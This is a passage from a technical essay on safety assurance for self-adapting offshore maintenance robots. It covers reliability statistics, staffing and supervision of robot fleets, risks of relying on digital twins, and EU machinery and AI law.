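*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller design, using a nuclear inspection robot as the example. Monitors check the assumptions behind each claim. If an assumption fails, or confidence in a claim drops below a threshold such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim. After a change to the robot, the software sorts the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. It then plans whether to replace the missing evidence by proof, simulation or manual review, based on cost and importance to safety.

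They have built only the part used during design, which reruns PRISM and rebuilds the argument whenever an engineer saves the file of required properties. As they describe it, changing only the model of the robot doesn't trigger an update. That is a significant gap for maintenance, because replacing a wheel changes the robot but not the requirements.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a way to update the confidence figure during operation. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. By its standard formula, 18 periods without a violation give a belief of 18/20, or 0.90. One violation then lowers it only to 18/21, or 0.86, which is a small drop for a broken safety rule. Herd and Heinemann's method raises confidence while no violations occur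 but cuts it promptly when one does, though this makes it somewhat less mathematically exact. They demonstrated it in a simulation of a car function that detects traffic cones.

A broken monitor also reports no violations, which would be a problem offshore. If the sensor on the wheel lock got stuck reading "closed", confidence in the lock would rise every day. The operator should count a period without reported violations as evidence only if the monitor has recently detected a staged violation.

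The main objection to automatic updating is that it removes the independent reviewer. A person who reads the offshore safety case might notice that it never mentions salt. Software that replaces an old test result with a new one leaves that omission in place. Worse, if the software that planned the repair also judges the evidence, one mistake can affect both the plan and the judgment.

Yan and colleagues assume that an engineer reviews the safety case before it goes to a certification authority, and Abeywickrama and colleagues reserve manual work for high-stakes claims. Keeping people involved is sensible but may not last as the number of changes grows. If each of 100 robots changed itself weekly, reviewing the 5,200 updates a year at half an hour each would take 2,600 hours, which is more than one full-time reviewer can manage.

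A reasonable compromise is to let software withdraw any claim but restore only those where the robot has repeated the same test and met the same limit. If the argument, the test or the limit has changed, a person outside the team that wrote the repair software should decide. (The law may require a new assessment as well.)

### How much driving proves that a robot is safe

An operator might hope to avoid these arguments by pointing to a long record without accidents. Suppose the claim is that a robot has less than one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is:

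$$P(\text{no failures})=e^{-\lambda T}$$

For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when the true rate is at the limit. That gives:

$$T=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{1/10{,}000}=30{,}000\text{ hours}$$

The 100 offshore robots could collect these hours in 300 hours each, or less than two weeks. If one dangerous failure occurred, they would need about 47,400 hours in total.

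The result gives limited assurance for the fleet, because its 100 robots run for a combined 876,000 hours a year. At a rate of one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, they would have about 88 a year. To support a limit of one a year across the fleet, all 100 would have to run for three years without a dangerous failure.

The calculation also depends on three conditions:

**The robots must be alike.** Suppose ten robots have locks from a bad batch and fail dangerously once per 1,000 hours, while the other 90 never do. The fleet's average is exactly the limit of one per 10,000 hours, and the two-week test has a 5% chance of finding nothing. A test with no failures would support a claim about the average robot, but those ten would fail dangerously at ten times the allowed rate. Hours from different robots can also be pooled only if the failure rate doesn't change with age. A bearing that wears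 out after 5,000 hours won't fail in a 300-hour test, however many robots are tested.

**Failures must be independent.** If the two weeks are in July, the 30,000 hours provide no evidence about a fault that appears only in frost. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that assuming independent, identical tests can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptable failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long series of tests. They instead include doubt about independence in the calculation, and illustrate this with a nuclear plant's protection system.

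**The design must stay the same.** This is the hardest condition for a self-adapting robot to meet. If hours count only towards the version that produced them, frequent changes leave very little evidence:

| Pattern of change | Hours on one version | Limit that a clean record supports |
|---|---|---|
| All robots share one version for a year | 876,000 | 1 failure per 292,000 hours |
| All robots share one version for a month | 73,000 | 1 per 24,000 hours |
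| Each robot changes itself every week | 168 | 1 per 56 hours |
| Each robot changes itself every day | 24 | 1 per 8 hours |

The small risks from each change also add up. If each weekly change has an independent 1% chance of introducing a dangerous fault, the chance of a year without one is about 59%.

### What earlier evidence can add

An operator who counts a robot's operating hours from before a software change as safety evidence has to justify doing so. Discarding everything learned about the robot seems too harsh when the change is slight.

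After a failure and a fix, an operator can start again from zero or keep the full record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the record is more conservative. With the simple formula above, this depends on when the failure happened. If a robot fails after 5,000 hours, it needs another 42,400 failure-free hours if the record is kept, compared with 30,000 for a fresh start. If it fails after 25,000 hours, it needs only another 22,400 with the record kept. A cautious operator can calculate both and use the larger number.

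Proofs, inspections and experience with similar robots can also count as evidence, and conservative Bayesian inference is one way to include them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the assessor states only the limited beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable result consistent with them. Strigini and Povyakalo used it in 2013 to calculate the lowest probability that a system's next runs would succeed, given earlier evidence of high reliability and a series of successes. Littlewood and colleagues later considered a system that replaces an older one or moves to a new environment, which is close to the offshore problem.

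As an example, suppose proofs and reviews justify a probability *p* that the software has no dangerous fault at all. In the least favourable case, any faulty version fails at just above the permitted rate, because that gives it the best chance of going unnoticed. After *T* clean hours, the probability that the software meets the limit is:

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)e^{-T/10{,}000}}$$

If *p* is 50%, reaching 95% takes 29,400 hours, so the earlier evidence reduces the time needed very little. If *p* is 80%, it takes 15,600 hours, and if *p* is 90%, only 7,500.

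A vaguer belief, such as an 80% chance that the failure rate is below the limit, doesn't help in the same way. The true rate could be just below the limit or just above it, and a clean record would be almost equally likely either way. In the least favourable case, the probability stays at 80% however long the robots run. Earlier evidence is therefore useful when it indicates that a dangerous fault is absent or that the failure rate is far below the limit.

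The assessor should choose *p* before seeing the test results and reconsider it whenever the software changes. A proof about the old version supports the new one only if it covers parts that did not change.

The safety case for a robot that changes often should probably rest its most important claims on parts that don't change. The driving software could adapt every week while the runtime monitor and fallback controller stayed the same, so evidence about those two would keep accumulating. But ordinary driving hours add little evidence about the fallback controller, because it is inactive for most of them. If it took over only five times in 30,000 hours and worked each time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% per takeover, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 1%, the operator would need about 300 takeovers without a failure and would have to trigger most of them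 on purpose.

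## Organising the remaining human supervision

Even if the offshore robots diagnose, repair and retest themselves, people on shore still have four jobs. They set the robots' limits, decide the cases that robots escalate, audit decisions that robots made alone, and send somebody out when a robot is stranded. Each job needs different information and allows a different amount of time:

| Job | What the person needs | How much time there is |
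|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Test results, the twin's validity range and records of past failures | Days or weeks, before the robot uses the limit |
| Deciding escalated cases | Raw readings from before and after the fault, pictures, the proposed plan, any rejected plans, and what will happen if nobody acts | As long as the robot can wait safely, with about 12 minutes of work per call |
| Auditing decisions that robots didn't escalate | A random sample of records, plus evidence that the robot didn't use | Days, though a mistake in shared software keeps spreading meanwhile |
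| Physical rescue | The robot's position, which parts are loose or live, how to cut the power, and a weather forecast | Hours or days to reach the substation |

Escalated cases are the hardest to organise, because a supervisor who has been doing something else doesn't yet know what is happening. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) reports that operators in manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to learn what the process was doing. That is longer than the 12-minute call, so the offshore robot has to wait in a safe state and send its recent history with the call. If a fault becomes dangerous within seconds, a supervisor can't respond in time, and the robot needs an automatic response, such as the rules for lost contact during a wheel swap.

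Supervisors also need a way to step in unasked, because a robot won't request help with a fault it has missed. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied people with different levels of expertise supervising a remote robot, and found a need both for robots that ask for help and for people who intervene without being asked.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to almost any automated system. Designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave people the rest, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over needs more skill than ordinary work, but automation removes the easier tasks that kept people in practice. Without that practice, their physical skills fade and they recall knowledge less efficiently.

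Watching the automation is also hard. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's vigilance studies from 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making people keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

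Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Offshore, this problem would take years to appear. The first supervisors may be technicians who changed hundreds of wheels by hand, but their successors may never have touched one. Bainbridge reported the same worry about plants in 1983, where former manual operators still supplied skills that later generations wouldn't have.

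### How well the evidence supports it

*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and its evidence for skill loss is its weakest part. Bainbridge describes studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth. She infers that an experienced operator who only monitors will come to resemble an inexperienced one. Her inference is plausible, but the studies compared different people instead of following the same people as they lost practice, so the offshore operator can't learn from them whether skills last for three months or three years.

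The evidence on attention is better, and it complicates her case. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) had people spend four hours supervising four simulated drones, a deliberately dull job that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to MIT News, the researchers filmed participants to record when they turned away from the screen. On average, participants were distracted almost half the time, and they became less able to keep their attention on the task.

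Distracted participants could still perform well, however. The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1% below the best, because he kept returning to the screen for long enough to help when needed. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. Participants also tended to react faster to system-generated events over the four hours. This is encouraging for calls for help that come with an alarm, but it gives little reassurance that supervisors would notice faults that don't trigger one.

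People can rely on automation too much or too little. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Wong and Seet showing that supervising more robots raises workload and can make people less aware of what is happening, while more automation may encourage complacency. Bainbridge describes the opposite problem, citing a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer advice made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

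Workload may affect which error people make. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that people left most of the responsibility to the computer when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If that holds for robots, an idle supervisor will approve too many bad repair plans and an overloaded one will reject too many good ones. Neither she nor the survey gives effect sizes for these findings, so they are more useful to an operator for deciding what to measure than for predicting how large the errors will be.

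### How many robots one person can supervise

The usual estimate is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, meaning how long it can work acceptably without attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, ran experiments on a related equation. In the version that Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from, the number of robots is:

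$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}}+1$$

If an offshore robot works alone for 16 hours (960 minutes) and then needs 12 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of robots one supervisor can handle, is 960/12 + 1 = 81. The supervisor helps one robot while the other 80 work, then moves straight to the next.

A supervisor with 81 robots would be constantly busy, which nobody can sustain for long. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy for more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit would reduce the number of robots to about 57. The formula also leaves out the time robots spend waiting for the supervisor, so Cummings and Mitchell add it to the interaction time. If a robot waits 12 minutes on average before the supervisor starts on its problem, the fan-out falls to 960/24 + 1 = 41.

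A robot may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In a simulation of drone control, waiting reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because supervisors didn't notice that a drone needed help. Capacity fell by 36% even when the drones were automated enough that people handled only exceptions. The same reductions would leave the offshore fleet with 27 or 52 robots instead of 81, although the simulation involved only four drones and a military task.

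People also misjudge how long robots can work alone. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, separate the time a robot can work alone from the time a person thinks it can. Their study found that both common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle, and their model predicts a larger shortfall as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. For example, a supervisor who trusts the offshore robot to work alone for only 8 of the 16 hours it can manage checks it twice as often, which reduces the fan-out to 41 even if no robot ever waits.

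Other recent studies report very different numbers of robots per person, partly because the people were doing different jobs. In the typical arrangement that *HELP* (2026) describes, two people supervise twelve robots that are still learning their tasks. One person only operates robots remotely. The other stays on the floor, resets the robots, and uses a portable keyboard to order a takeover when a robot is going wrong.

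*Reverse to Advance* (2026) instead estimates the load from measurements of a single robot. On a test tube task, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in a 1,365-second run, so ten such robots would keep one person busy 31% of the time. For three other tasks, the figure was between 9% and 24%. The paper notes that these averages give no upper bound on how many robots call for help at once or how long they wait.

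*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In a US military field exercise in 2021, two trained commanders took turns directing a mixed swarm of ground robots and drones through a virtual reality display. Software estimated their workload from measurements that included speech and physical activity, and classed them as overloaded in only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates.

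This is good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots through a mission, but weaker evidence that one person could handle their faults. The commanders usually gave an order to a whole group, such as to survey a building, and software chose suitable robots. A drone with a low battery could automatically swap with another. An offshore supervisor dealing with a suspect bearing has to diagnose a problem in one wheel on one robot. The study measured workload and missions completed, not how well people make such diagnoses.

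### Two ways to staff the offshore fleet

Suppose all 100 offshore robots are working and each call takes 12 minutes. The calls include routine questions and requests for approval as well as faults. The workload depends on how often each robot calls:

| | One call per robot every 16 hours | One call per robot every 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per hour from the fleet | 6.25 | 0.625 |
| Average time between calls | 9.6 minutes | 96 minutes |
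| Work per hour | 75 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Share of one person's time | 125% | 12.5% |

In the first case, one person falls 15 minutes further behind every hour and ends an eight-hour shift with ten calls unanswered. Two people would each be busy 62.5% of the time, which is below the 70% limit. The operator could also try to shorten the calls, but each would have to take less than 6.7 minutes to keep one person under 70%. Meeting that target by approving whatever the robot proposes would not be real supervision.

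In the second case, one person has plenty of time but little to do. The average gap between calls is more than three times the longest interval in the boredom experiment. Most of the five calls in a shift would be routine and give little practice with difficult faults. If only 35 calls a year concern faults that the robots couldn't repair, as in the earlier example, and five people share round-the-clock shifts all year, each person handles about seven such faults a year, which amounts to 84 minutes of practice.

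Better robots therefore move the operator from the first problem to the second. Giving the idle supervisor another 400 robots would keep them busy 62.5% of the time again, but a bad day would then involve 500 robots.

### When the calls arrive together

In the quiet case, if calls are independent, the supervisor is busy for one new call in eight, and the average wait is under a minute. But robots that share software and weather don't fail independently. If a cold morning thickens the grease on 20 robots and all 20 call at once, the last waits 3 hours and 48 minutes, although the average workload hasn't changed.

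In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs robotaxis. Its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

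SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, gives a less favourable account, in which more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and one or more cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to respond to them, taking almost an hour in one case.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Those figures aren't from the day of the power cut, and some of the fleet is always parked. But a ratio that works on an ordinary day is very weak evidence that there will be enough assistants when hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once.

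Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively, and by setting up a system to rank problems by urgency. The first measure reduces calls by removing some human checks, so it is safe only if the cars make good decisions on their own.

If 20 of the offshore operator's robots report the same symptom, the software can also group the calls so that the supervisor investigates once. A wrong answer would then affect all 20, so the supervisor should try any answer on one robot first. Research systems can also direct supervisors to the robots at greatest risk. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes one, Fleet-DAgger, but notes that it ignores network delays and assumes people can switch between robots instantly.

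### Keeping supervisors in practice

The supervisor with the quiet workload has 52 spare minutes an hour, which the operator can use in several ways. No strong evidence supports any of these uses for robot maintenance, so the operator has to judge them mainly by how well they fit the problem.

**Random audits** are the most useful in themselves, because they look for faults that robots missed. Reviewing all 841 repairs that the fleet logs as successful each year would take only 168 hours, at 12 minutes each. Sampling is more useful for the hundreds of thousands of checks in which a robot decided that nothing was wrong. If 1% of those decisions are mistaken, a random sample of about 300, which would take 60 hours to audit, has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. The auditor still has to recognise the mistake, and will probably agree with the robot after reading its conclusion first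 or when given only the data that misled it.

**Planted test faults** show how often supervisors recognise a fault. For example, the software could insert a recording of a worn bearing among the audits and reveal that it was a test after the supervisor has decided. If a supervisor finds all 20 planted faults, the operator can be 95% confident that their true detection rate for such faults is above 86%. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because they then stop trusting it. Planting faults in recordings rather than in working robots reduces that risk, but supervisors may start to assume that a real fault is another test. They should have to treat every fault as real until they have finished handling it.

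**Drills** address skill loss most directly. Bainbridge prefers to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, with simulator practice as the alternative. A crude simulator is enough to teach basic behaviour, but fast and accurate reactions need a realistic one. Offshore, a supervisor could drive one robot remotely for 15 minutes per shift and rehearse a failed wheel swap each month. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. The operator should be careful about using the twin as the simulator, because if the twin omits salt, supervisors will not practise dealing with its effects.

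**Explanations from the twin** save time because a supervisor who can trace an alarm to a rule about bearings doesn't have to diagnose it from scratch. They are also the remedy most likely to increase over-reliance. Bainbridge suggests that people may learn less when information is presented so well that they don't have to think about it. A simple precaution is to show the readings first and have the supervisor record a likely cause before the explanation appears. This takes longer, so it is better suited to quiet days.

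To cope with half-hour attention spans, it makes more sense for one person to rotate between calls, audits and drills during a shift than for someone new to take over every 30 minutes. A newcomer who needs 15 to 30 minutes to understand the situation would spend at least half of each turn catching up. The boredom experiment gives some support for rotating tasks, because deliberate switching worked for at least one participant. Over a longer period, supervisors could also take turns visiting the substations, where they would handle worn parts again.

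**A second supervisor** helps most when several calls arrive at once. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tested a way for a nursing robot to divide its failures between a remote operator and one on site. Twenty people took part in pairs, and whoever received a failure had to pause their main task to deal with it. The method spread the recovery work between them, but this result doesn't show whether two supervisors catch each other's mistakes. On a quiet shift, a second supervisor also halves each person's practice. For the offshore fleet, a second person who does other work nearby and joins when the queue grows would be better than two people waiting for the same rare call.

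### Seeing the robot only through its twin

All these remedies fail in the same way if the supervisor can see the robot only through its digital twin. With the salted motor, the supervisor would see the twin's 90 °C instead of the real 105 °C, and the alarm, forecast and explanation would all use the same wrong number. Finding the error requires comparing the twin with the robot, so neither more experience nor a second supervisor at the same screen would help.

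The display can also look normal after the data have stopped, because a twin can keep predicting the robot's movements and drawing them on the screen when the link to the substation fails. The display should therefore show when a sensor last measured each value, and predicted values should look different from measured ones.

The swarm display that Adams and colleagues used shows how much a supervisor can accept without checking. The commander could not see the robots directly, the robots sometimes lost contact, and GPS errors made their positions on the virtual map approximate. Some of the robots on the map could also be simulated. The commander controlled these exactly like real ones, and a grey dashed box distinguished the two. This was a sensible way to enlarge the swarm in a military exercise, but a similar display used for maintenance could show a repaired wheel that exists only in the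 twin.

Bainbridge saw an early form of this problem in control rooms that were replacing instruments with computer displays. She called the suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to the operator and use software for the details ironic but sensible. She also warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing failure by compensating for it until the failure is beyond control.

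For the offshore robot, the easiest independent view to provide is the raw sensor reading, sent without passing through the twin and displayed beside the twin's prediction. This makes a gap of 15 degrees obvious. The sensor may be wrong too, so the operator also needs a view from outside the robot. A fixed camera at the charging dock could show a crust of salt, a crooked wheel or an empty dock where the twin shows a parked robot. The partner robot's camera can reach more places but is less independent, because the partner runs the same software. Audits are the best time to use these views, since a supervisor who opens the camera only after an alarm won't see a fault that the twin has missed.

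### Whether anyone should be on site

The case for removing people from offshore sites is strong. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that transporting engineers for inspections accounts for about 80% of offshore wind maintenance costs. They also cite 344 incidents with the potential for serious harm across the industry in 2016, and 252 in 2019. Help takes longer to arrive as wind farms move further from shore. Farrell and colleagues make a similar case for nuclear sites, where autonomous machines can reduce the need for people to enter dangerous areas. The incident counts show that the work is hazardous, but not how many incidents robots would prevent. Mitchell and colleagues found that most of the robots they surveyed still needed people present to support them.

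One reason to keep somebody nearby is that people notice problems without being asked to look for them. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which concerns automated laboratories, points out that ordinary safety practice assumes a trained person in the room. A chemist recognises when a reaction is about to run out of control, and a materials scientist notices that a machine is failing before it stops working. Sensors and rules can replace those people only for the signs that designers thought of, which might not include salt on a motor.

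Someone also has to move a machine that can't move itself. Roads and staff were close by for the 63 manual retrievals in San Francisco, but emergency crews still had to remove at least two of the cars. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven vehicle companies about remote assistance in 2026, argues that a vehicle with nobody on board needs far stricter remote safeguards than one with a human backup at the wheel. By the same reasoning, the operator should improve remote supervision before withdrawing the technicians.

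Offshore, a reasonable compromise is to have nobody living on the substation but a trained crew within reach. Suppose ten robots a year need physical rescue. Sending a boat each time means up to ten extra trips, some in poor weather. Four planned rounds of the substations a year would let the crew choose calm days, but a stranded robot would wait more than six weeks on average. The operator can accept that wait for a robot parked in a corner, but not for one blocking an emergency exit. The planned rounds also let technicians inspect robots that appear healthy. Before anyone goes aboard, the crew needs a switch that stops every robot there and keeps it stopped, and that neither the twin nor the supervisor on shore can override.

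## Meeting the law on machines that change themselves

When a robot changes its own wheel, speed limit or software, somebody still has to answer for the result. In the EU, the main rules will soon come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation for short. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. (The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary of the law, gives 14 January, but the EU later corrected the date.)

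Before anyone uses a machine, its manufacturer must assess its risks, show that it meets a list of essential health and safety requirements, and put the CE mark on it. A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

This example assumes that EU law covers the invented offshore substations and that they are fixed to the seabed. (The regulation excludes machinery installed on mobile offshore units, which might exempt robots on a floating substation.) Under the regulation, several machines count as one if they serve the same purpose and are controlled so that they work as a whole. The inspection robot and its partner probably meet this test, so somebody has to assess the risks of the pair as well as those of each robot. If the operator buys the two robots from different companies and combines them itself, it is probably responsible for assessing the pair.

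### Rules for autonomous robots

The regulation has specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which performs its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person monitor it remotely. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and may do so only when they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.

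A veto on a wheel swap is a stop command, so it fits these rules. Approving a swap or raising a speed limit isn't on the list, so the offshore operator would need a separate, controlled way to do those things, such as a maintenance mode.

The supervisor must also receive "a complete and accurate view" of the robot's operation, movement and safe positioning. A screen that still shows the twin's predictions after the link to the robot has failed would not meet this requirement.

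The robot must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. The regulation doesn't specify whether a broken link makes the function inactive. It describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so a supervisor can presumably look away, but on a cautious reading, a robot without a link should stop working. A lost connection must not make the robot drop what it is holding, though, so the partner should keep its grip on an unlocked wheel.

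The robot's control system has to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives the orders. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on an alert supervisor to prevent collisions. The design must also avoid monitoring that requires long periods of concentration, a requirement consistent with the evidence on boredom. The rules on the supervisory function don't limit how many robots one person may supervise.

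The rules on learning resemble the practice of not letting software loosen its own limits. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the robot nor its users may change settings or rules in ways that could be dangerous, including while the robot is learning. A self-evolving robot must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

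Finally, the robot has to keep records. It must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to that software, authorised or not. The log of interventions and safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. Self-evolving systems must also keep data on their software's safety decisions for one year.

A one-year retention period is short for maintenance. If a wheel module lasts 400 days, the robot could delete the decision data from the day the module was fitted while the module still has 35 days of use left. The regulation requires these records only as evidence of conformity for the authorities, so the operator should keep its own maintenance history for longer.

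### When a change makes someone a manufacturer

A person or company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including a new conformity assessment. (This doesn't apply to consumers who modify their own machines.) A change is substantial only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Somebody makes it by physical or digital means after the machine's sale or first use.
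2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

The European Union adds in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal rules, that repair and maintenance don't count if the machine still meets the safety requirements.

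The second condition matters most for a robot that changes itself. A change the manufacturer planned isn't a substantial modification, but the manufacturer must cover it in the original risk assessment. That assessment must include foreseen software updates and any intended evolution in the robot's behaviour. A manufacturer that advertises a robot as self-adapting therefore accepts more responsibility for how the robot later changes.

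The fourth condition is odd because it depends on the remedy needed rather than the size of the risk. A change could make a robot much more dangerous and still not count as substantial, if it didn't require anyone to add a protective device or strengthen anything.

### What "self-evolving" means

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but for six categories the regulation requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. Two of these categories concern "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system.

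The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could mean only behaviour that keeps changing after delivery, or it could include any behaviour produced by machine learning, even that of a neural network that engineers froze before sale.

The wording favours the narrow reading. If every use of machine learning qualified, the words "self-evolving" would add nothing. The rules on risk assessment also refer to an "intended evolution" during the machine's life, which a frozen network doesn't have.

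The best argument for the broad reading comes from the purpose of the list. The EU can add a category that presents a serious risk if suitable standards are missing or the existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain. Both problems can affect a frozen network. This is a reasonable argument for expanding the list, but a weaker one for interpreting its current wording broadly.

Changing by itself isn't enough on either reading, because the system must also use machine learning and ensure a safety function. A safety function reduces a risk to people, so a fault detector that only saves the operator money doesn't have one. The two readings would probably give these results:

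| Change | Compulsory independent assessment? |
|---|---|
| A twin re-fits its friction value to plan wheel swaps | No, because planning swaps isn't a safety function |
| A twin re-fits a value that sets a speed limit protecting people | Unclear, because a Kalman filter may not count as machine learning |
| A controller retunes itself with a fixed formula | Probably not, because it doesn't use machine learning |
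| A network retrains on the robot and decides when to stop for people's safety | Yes, on both readings |
| A network does the same job but can't change after delivery | Only on the broad reading |

The dispute matters less for devices that detect people, which are on a second list. Their manufacturers may assess them without an independent body only if they have followed harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has recognised as a way of meeting the law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a commentary from a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that there are no such machinery standards for AI yet. A separately sold person detector with a frozen network would therefore probably need independent assessment however the dispute is resolved.

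### Did the old directive ban learned control?

The older Machinery Directive required that faults and errors in control logic not lead to hazardous situations, and that a machine's parameters not change in an uncontrolled way where this could be dangerous. It did not ban machine learning. RoboSAPIENS's designers stated in 2024 that the directive barred robots with learned control, but its wording doesn't support this as a general claim.

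The European Union's recitals also count against the claim that the directive banned machines that can learn new actions. They describe such machinery as already on the market and conclude that the directive had "gaps" in its treatment of AI and robotics.

The claim is more plausible as a complaint about how the law worked in practice. A manufacturer had to show that errors in the control logic wouldn't cause harm, which is difficult for a large neural network. A cautious manufacturer might well have treated this requirement as a ban on such networks.

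The new regulation explicitly mentions learning. It gives manufacturers a way to sell self-evolving safety systems, but requires a notified body to assess them and forbids the systems from making dangerous changes to settings on their own. In these respects it is stricter than the directive, which supposedly banned such systems.

### How the AI Act reaches robots

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in machinery is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the machine itself, and the product belongs to a category that requires independent assessment. This includes products whose manufacturers can avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards, according to the UK government's memorandum in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. The UK government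 expects relatively few machines to qualify at present.

The AI Act was going to apply these duties to machinery directly, until the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved machinery into a group of products to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply. That change took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

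The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on:

- risk management, data quality and technical documentation
- automatic logs and instructions for users
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents

The Department for the Economy's summary leaves human oversight off its list of examples, but the UK memorandum in the same document includes it. The legal text covers human oversight because it refers to the whole section of the AI Act that contains the oversight rule.

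However, the text doesn't tell the Commission to carry over the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, which include assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A robot manufacturer will therefore have to make oversight possible, but this route won't require the offshore operator to provide a competent supervisor. Workplace safety law might still require one.

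EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the effect depends on the requirements the Commission writes. The exemption from most of the AI Act is already in force and isn't conditional on those requirements, so if the Commission is late, AI in machinery will temporarily be subject to neither the exempted duties nor the new ones.

Manufacturers also can't avoid the rules on safety components by giving their AI a harmless-sounding label. Under European Union law, AI used solely for convenience, automation or better performance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A "performance optimiser" whose failure could make a robot hit somebody is therefore a safety component.

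### Standards for robots and their maintenance

The current safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025, has one part on the robot and another on the installation around it. Compared with the 2011 edition, it has more explicit requirements for safety functions, adds cybersecurity, and includes guidance on robots working near people, which used to be in a separate document. It covers robot arms, including arms on mobile platforms, so it is more relevant to the offshore partner than to the inspection robot. It doesn't provide a method for showing that a retrained network is still safe.

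A manufacturer that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply only if the EU has published a reference to that standard, and only with the requirements it covers. For the AI requirements, manufacturers can use standards recognised under the AI Act until there are AI standards for machinery.

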